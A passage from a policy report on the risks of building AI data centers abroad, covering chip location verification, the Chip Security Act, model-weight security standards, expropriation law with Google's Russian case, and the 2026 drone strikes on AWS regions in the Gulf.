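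The second part relies on timing how quickly a chip answers a server. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports that, according to an Nvidia official, communication with the company's servers would give a sense of a chip's location, about as well as other internet services can. If a trusted server in Singapore gets an answer in two milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 400 kilometers through optical fiber there and back, so the chip is within 200 kilometers. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometers from Johor, and a round trip takes at least 20 milliseconds.

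A quick answer shows that the chip is nearby, but a slow one doesn't show that it is far away, because congestion or an indirect cable route can delay a signal from next door. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to reliably tell southern Johor from Singapore or one data center from its neighbor, so the check would miss a sale to another company across the street. Voltgrid News adds that a well-resourced adversary might make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

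A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. If a company in Shanghai rents GPUs in Johor, they will all pass the location check, so BIS still needs the operator's customer records.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Neoclouds are companies that mainly rent out GPUs. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia will continue to inspect customers' sites. Earlier that month, Nvidia had reportedly made monitoring a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in Southeast Asia (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

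The 100,000 GPUs are a third of the number Qatar alone may receive by the end of 2028. Nvidia has not given a date for the new requirement, listed the chips it covers or explained what will happen to a neocloud that refuses. The requirement does not apply to American hyperscalers, so BIS will learn more from it about the local firms that American companies rent from than about the sites those companies own.

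Some sellers expect to benefit. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin the company would gladly promise to use the tool if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs. He also worried that the new export rules were "vilifying an entire region" and slowing sales to honest customers.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of check on where exported chips end up. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether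 a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", as far as is practicable with techniques that are feasible at enactment.

The act does not require electronic tracking, though it is known as a tracking bill. The mechanism could be site inspections, company statements or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), and the Commerce Department would choose. If it chose inspections, the act might do little more than make mandatory what BIS and Nvidia already do. Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly objects that the text requires "periodic" inspections but not surprise ones. An owner could move whatever it wanted to hide before the inspectors arrived.

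The quoted wording applies to any covered chip that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country, whether its owner is American or foreign. So Amazon's new chips in Jakarta would need the mechanism, just like a local firm's. Chips that had already arrived appear not to need it until someone sold or moved them.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's own representatives had responded in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Its decision to require Fleet Intelligence a few weeks later supports Foster's account that basic checks are possible. It is unclear whether they would stop a determined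 smuggler, and Nvidia would not answer that question when Reuters asked, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

Faisal reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3 that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Senator Tim Scott backed three chip measures for the annual defense bill that day, including the act, which was not yet law as of December 4. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the act, wants to be able to tell which country each exported chip goes to. Timing signals could usually show this, if the chip is new enough to have a verifiable identity and somebody investigates when it stops responding.

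### Security standards for model weights

Location checks protect the hardware, but the most valuable thing in a data center may be the model weights stored there. Brookings lists theft of those weights among the main risks of building abroad, along with sabotage and covert access that would let someone manipulate an AI system. It expects the risk to depend on whether an American hyperscaler or a foreign company runs the site, what work the site does and how closely the host country is aligned with the United States.

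The best-known standard comes from the research organization RAND. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the attackers that each should withstand:

- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: skilled individuals and small groups that spend modest sums.
- Level 3: criminal organizations and malicious insiders.
- Level 4: routine operations by the most capable states.
- Level 5: those states' highest-priority operations.

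RAND concluded that companies could not reach the fifth level at the time and would need help from national security agencies to do so. Its recommendations include keeping fewer copies of the weights, limiting how many people and programs can access them, and having independent teams test the defenses.

Some AI companies have adopted standards of their own. In May 2025 Anthropic put more than 100 security controls around its most capable model at the time. It required two people to approve access to the model's weights and limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. The limit makes weights slow to steal because they are large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which would take more than nine days to copy at 10 megabits per second. Anthropic designed these controls mainly against criminals and other non-state attackers, not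 the most sophisticated state operations.

A data center abroad needs more protection than these levels might suggest, because the host's intelligence service is already in the country and may know the guards, the landlord and the telephone company. Even a state with modest hacking skills could be a serious threat to a building on its own territory. Keeping the weights encrypted on disk and the keys in another country helps when the servers are off, but the weights have to be in use on the site while a model is answering questions or training.

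The company's most effective decision may be which models to send abroad. A site that only runs models for users needs just the finished weights of the models it offers, so the company can keep unreleased models at home. A large training cluster in the Gulf would hold the newest model for months, before the company had tested what it could do. The case for a high security level is therefore much stronger for training sites than for ordinary cloud regions, even if both have the same owner.

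US export rules no longer include a general standard for protecting model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required approved operators to meet FedRAMP High, the security baseline for the federal government's most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, but BIS never enforced the rule. Commerce can still write standards into individual licenses, and has presumably done so in the Gulf. The companies on the UAE's approval list receive their chips without such licenses, so unless they have made separate promises, the protection of weights there depends largely on what each company considers adequate.

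## Seizure and armed attack

If a host country seizes a US-owned data center, the owner can shut off the software remotely but will probably never get the machines back. International law entitles the owner to compensation, which usually comes years later. No government appears to have seized a large AI data center. However, Iranian drone attacks put two of Amazon's cloud regions out of service in 2026, and neither had fully recovered by mid-November.

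### Expropriation and what the owner can recover

A state may take private property on its territory, which lawyers call expropriation. The law firm BCLP, writing about Russian plans to seize foreign companies' assets, describes this as a sovereign right that carries a duty to pay fair market value. Expropriation can also be indirect, when the owner keeps legal title but loses nearly all use of the property. If the Emirates permanently locked the American company out of its leased hall near Abu Dhabi, that would probably count as indirect expropriation, even if nobody disputed who owned the servers.

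The owner also needs somewhere to bring its claim. Local judges may side with their government, and courts elsewhere are generally reluctant to rule on what a foreign state does in its own territory. Investment treaties let a company from one country take the other country's government to arbitration instead. Russia's treaties, for example, consistently promise investors "fair and equitable treatment", according to the Kluwer Arbitration Blog (2022).

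Investment agreements protect American owners in only some host countries. The United States has an investment treaty with Bahrain and a trade agreement with Singapore that contains similar rules, but it has nothing comparable with the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Malaysia or Indonesia. A company can sometimes get protection by holding its data center through a subsidiary in a third country that has a treaty with the host country. Britain, for instance, has had one with the UAE since the 1990s. The company has to arrange this early, because tribunals have dismissed claims from investors that restructured once they saw a dispute coming.

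The legal remedies for a seizure also depend on who owns the chips. If a Gulf government seized chips belonging to a local firm, that firm could not bring a treaty claim against its own government, and the American company renting the chips might be able to claim little more than its prepaid rent.

An owner that wins its case normally gets money. Under the agreement with Singapore, a tribunal can order the government to return the property, but the government may pay damages instead. The award is based on what the chips were worth when the government took them, plus interest, so the owner does not bear their later loss of value. But cases often take three to five years, so the owner has to buy replacements long before it is paid.

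Collecting the money can take even longer. In 2014 a tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Russia fought the award in the Dutch courts until 2025, about 20 years after the shareholders began their case. OSW, a Polish research institute, still considers their chances of recovering the full amount slim, because the sum is so large and Russia obstructs attempts to seize its assets abroad.

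Governments have sometimes settled such claims in bulk. King & Spalding's *Russia's Recent Actions Against Foreign Investors Will Give Rise to Claims* gives two examples. After the Iranian revolution, the United States released frozen Iranian assets in a deal that freed the American hostages in Tehran and sent American companies' claims to a special tribunal. A United Nations commission compensated the victims of Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait and made its last payment in 2022.

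### Google's Russian subsidiary

The closest precedent for the seizure of an AI data center is Russia's treatment of Google's local subsidiary. In April 2022, two months after the invasion of Ukraine, a Moscow court froze the subsidiary's bank accounts and impounded its property, together worth about 500 million rubles ($6.6 million). The court did this to secure any damages in a lawsuit by a Gazprom media company, which had sued because Google refused to restore its YouTube channel, according to RFE/RL's *Moscow Court Seizes Google Property As YouTube Lawsuit Proceeds* (2022). TechCentral's *Russia seizes Google's bank account, forcing bankruptcy* (2022) reported that by May, Google was planning to put the subsidiary into bankruptcy because the authorities had taken its bank account and it could no longer operate.

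A Russian court declared Google's subsidiary bankrupt in October 2023. An insolvency manager took control and began looking for money elsewhere. According to the Russian state news agency TASS, one claim concerned 9.5 billion rubles ($106 million) in dividends that the subsidiary had paid to another Google company shortly before the bankruptcy.

In December 2025 the manager obtained a temporary freeze on about €110 million of Google's assets in France, according to Reuters' *Google faces $129 million French asset freeze after Russian ruling, documents show* (2025). A Belgian court froze another €115 million, The Insider reported. The two freezes total about 40 times what the Moscow court froze in April 2022, though neither is a final ruling that Google must pay.

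Google's Irish company tried to stop the manager's lawsuits through commercial arbitration. A Moscow court ordered it to drop the arbitration or risk a penalty of about $800 million (Kulkov and Ivanova, *Russian court imposes anti-arbitration injunction on Google Ireland Ltd*).

Google had no cloud region in Russia, so it lost mostly cash, but the case suggests how a data center seizure might unfold. A host government that takes over the local subsidiary gets its contracts and legal claims as well as its property. If that subsidiary owned the servers, its new manager could sue the American parent for locking them remotely, possibly in a country where the parent has substantial assets.

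Google did leave behind the cache servers that Russian internet providers hosted to keep copies of popular videos close to viewers. In July 2024 the telephone company Rostelecom blamed slow YouTube playback on Google's failure to maintain them. A senior Russian legislator soon acknowledged that the slowdown was deliberate, so the episode is poor evidence of how quickly abandoned equipment fails.

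### Why a host might leave the machines alone

A Gulf or Asian government has much more to lose from a seizure than Russia had. It would first lose the next generation of chips, since BIS could stop licensing them the same day. A government that wants to lead in AI would be giving up a regular supply of new machines for one batch of aging ones.

Gulf states also depend on the United States for air defense and host its military bases. Their sovereign funds hold large American assets, which Washington could freeze as it froze Iran's in 1979. Malaysia and Singapore rely less on American protection, but both export large amounts of electronics to the United States and have spent decades persuading foreign manufacturers that their factories are safe there. A seizure would alarm all of those manufacturers, including the ones not involved in AI.

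These reasons are strong in ordinary times, but they depend on the host still having something to lose. By April 2022, Western governments had already frozen much of Russia's central bank reserves and banned chip sales to it, so Moscow had little more to lose by taking Google's bank account. A host that expected to lose its chip supply anyway would be in a similar position. Just Security suggests that a Gulf government might also seize data centers if it decided that AI had become too strategically important to leave in foreign hands.

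A host can also gain leverage without seizing the machines, because the owner can't easily move a data center. Brookings compares this dependence on host countries to the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, though it accepts that AI data centers are unlikely to become so concentrated. It also warns that the United States could make new security commitments to defend them.

There is not yet much reason to worry about the industry as a whole, since even the full Abu Dhabi campus would be only about a ninth the size of the American pipeline. A single company could be far more exposed. If OpenAI trained its newest model in Abu Dhabi and had no spare cluster of that size at home, the Emirates might be able to win a concession by delaying a permit or faking a power fault in the middle of training, without having to admit to a threat.

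### The strikes of March 2026

AWS divides each cloud region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers with their own power and cooling, far enough from the next zone that a fire or flood should not hit both. The UAE region has three. AWS wrote in its public status log that "objects" struck a data center in one zone at about 4:30 p.m. local time on March 1 and started a fire. Firefighters cut the power, including the generators, and AWS had to wait for permission to turn it back on.

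AWS had designed for this kind of loss. Its main storage service kept working, and customers who had spread their programs across several zones were not affected. About 17 hours later, AWS reported trouble in a second UAE zone and in one in Bahrain within minutes of each other. With two of the three UAE zones down, the storage service began to fail, customers could not start new machines anywhere in the region, and the website they use to manage their accounts stopped working properly. AWS had at first described a "localized power issue". On the evening of March 2, US time, it said drones had caused the damage, hitting two UAE sites directly and landing close to one in Bahrain.

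Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Iranian state media gave the same reason for the Bahrain strike specifically, and also cited intelligence work. AWS's account, in which a drone landed nearby, only partly supports this, because the drone may have missed its target or been aimed at something else.

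Under the laws of war, a civilian building can become a lawful target if its use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Amazon supplies cloud services to the US military, but there is no public evidence that the Bahrain site was doing this work. Cloud customers share buildings, so one military customer could expose a bank's or hospital's systems to attack, and the bank or hospital would have no way of knowing that customer was there.

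AWS's estimate of the repair time grew from "multiple hours" on March 1 to "at least a day" on March 2 and "several months" by the end of April.

| 2026 | UAE region | Bahrain region |
|---|---|---|
| March 1–2 | Two of three zones lose power | One zone loses power |
| March 23–24 | No new public update | Customers report a second zone failing |
| April 30 | Cannot reliably run customers' programs | Unavailable |
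| September 15 | Data held only in one zone is lost; work continues on the other two | Data held only in the region is lost |
| Mid-November | Still disrupted | Still disrupted; next update due in early 2027 |

The date of Bahrain's second failure is uncertain. AWS puts it in April, but *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), from the networking company Alkira, lists a second zone going down on March 23. w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) also described Reuters reports of a new disruption linked to drones. The zone may have recovered briefly before failing for good.

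AWS concluded in September that the damage in Bahrain had "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". Spreading data across availability zones (AZs) protects against accidents, which rarely affect two zones at once. But an attacker can deliberately target more than one, and the drones hit a second zone while the first was still without power.

### What customers did and lost

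On March 1 AWS told customers to move to an unaffected zone in the same region. A day later it recommended other regions, "ideally in Europe". The disruption affected businesses, financial institutions and government bodies, according to The National (2026). Companies that sell services built on AWS passed the advice on. Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma Access : AWS Bahrain Deployments* (2026) suggested that the security firm's customers move to Europe or India.

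Most customers moved their systems out of Bahrain before the region failed completely, according to AWS. Those who stayed could not move afterward. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* told database users that their systems in Bahrain could no longer be copied, backed up or restored, and that data held only there could not be recovered. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that AWS helped some remaining customers find ways to manage without the missing data.

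Moving abroad was simplest for customers whose data could legally leave the country. Many governments require banks or public bodies to store certain records at home. This protects the records from foreign courts but keeps every copy within range of the same drones. A data embassy, like Estonia's in Luxembourg, avoids this problem by storing copies abroad.

AWS's list of disrupted services in the UAE included Bedrock, which provides access to AI models, and SageMaker, which customers use to train their own. AWS has not published how many AI chips it lost. An AI company would probably have lost little that was irreplaceable, because it keeps copies of its model weights elsewhere. Finding spare chips would have been harder, because AWS had to limit new machines in the UAE as customers moved to its remaining capacity, and AI chips are scarce even in peacetime.

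### Air defense and insurance

Iran threatened other data centers in the region after the strikes. Markovic thinks further attacks on Amazon's sites are likely, and points out that Iran had targeted Gulf states that host American military bases. The American protection that discourages a Gulf government from seizing a data center may therefore also make the data center a target.

Brookings lists reinforced buildings, underground sites, jamming and air defense as possible protection, but doubts that they would reliably stop a long series of cheap drone attacks or protect the power supply. Common estimates put an Iranian Shahed drone at $20,000 to $50,000 and a Patriot interceptor missile at around $4 million. The chips in the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE could be worth about $3 billion, so firing several interceptors to protect them would make financial sense. But the defender may run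 out of missiles before the attacker runs out of drones, and airports, power stations and desalination plants also need protection.

By September the UAE was considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. A bunker would protect the servers, but they would still have to release heat and draw power from outside, which leaves cooling equipment and transformers exposed. Emirati officials' plan to spread the Abu Dhabi campus over several locations would limit the damage from any one strike. Dispersal suits inference better than large training runs, which need fast links between chips.

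Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war. Companies can buy separate cover for political violence and expropriation, though insurers tend to raise prices or withdraw after an attack. Amazon can afford to absorb such losses, since it plans to spend $220 billion this year, mostly on infrastructure, according to Haranas. A local developer that has borrowed billions for one campus can't absorb them, and its lenders will normally require insurance. Expensive war cover is therefore a bigger obstacle to leased sites and projects like Stargate UAE than to a hyperscaler's own buildings.

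Cloud customers have less protection than either. AWS's standard contract excuses it from liability for failures caused by war, so a business that lost its only copy of a database in Bahrain probably has no claim against Amazon.

An investment treaty would not help Amazon much either. Such treaties often promise foreign property "full protection and security", but tribunals read this as a duty to take reasonable care. In 1990 a tribunal ordered Sri Lanka to pay an investor $460,000 after government forces destroyed a shrimp farm during an operation against rebels, because the government had not taken reasonable precautions. Bahrain could answer that it had tried to shoot the drones down. Iran is the obvious party to pay, but Amazon would probably get nothing from Iran without a peace settlement that set up a claims commission like the one for Kuwait.

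### Whether the strikes slowed building in the Gulf

Brookings argues that no agreement with a host country can guarantee a data center's physical safety. A Gulf government can keep a promise to exclude Chinese tenants or admit American inspectors on its own, but preventing a drone strike also depends on Iran, which is not a party to these agreements. Brookings adds that the harm may be irreversible, as the loss of data in Bahrain shows.

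Washington has nonetheless approved more chips for the Gulf since the strikes, including under the July rule for the UAE and the November agreement with Qatar. The war helped the UAE win approval. Emirati officials approached the White House soon after it began and pointed to India, which gained trade privileges after becoming a major US defense partner in 2016, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that being a good partner against Iran does not prove that the UAE can keep a data center secure.

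Companies have mostly kept building as well. Stargate UAE, Amazon's Saudi region and Humain's expansion were still going ahead in the fall. Amazon is replacing its damaged equipment in the UAE, but has promised Bahrain only long-term support. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) described the outages as a test of the region's multibillion-dollar ambitions. The clearest changes to plans so far are a proposal to disperse the Abu Dhabi campus and the movement of existing customers to other regions.

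The continued building shows that governments and companies think the risk is worth taking, not that Brookings is wrong. Some of them had already spent too much to withdraw easily. Companies can also limit their losses by choosing what to run at each site. If a company loses a site that answers users' questions, it can move the work to another region within hours if there are spare chips, and it can buy new hardware. Losing a site halfway through training a leading model could set the company back months, even with the latest saved copy safe in another country, because few other clusters would be large enough to finish the training.
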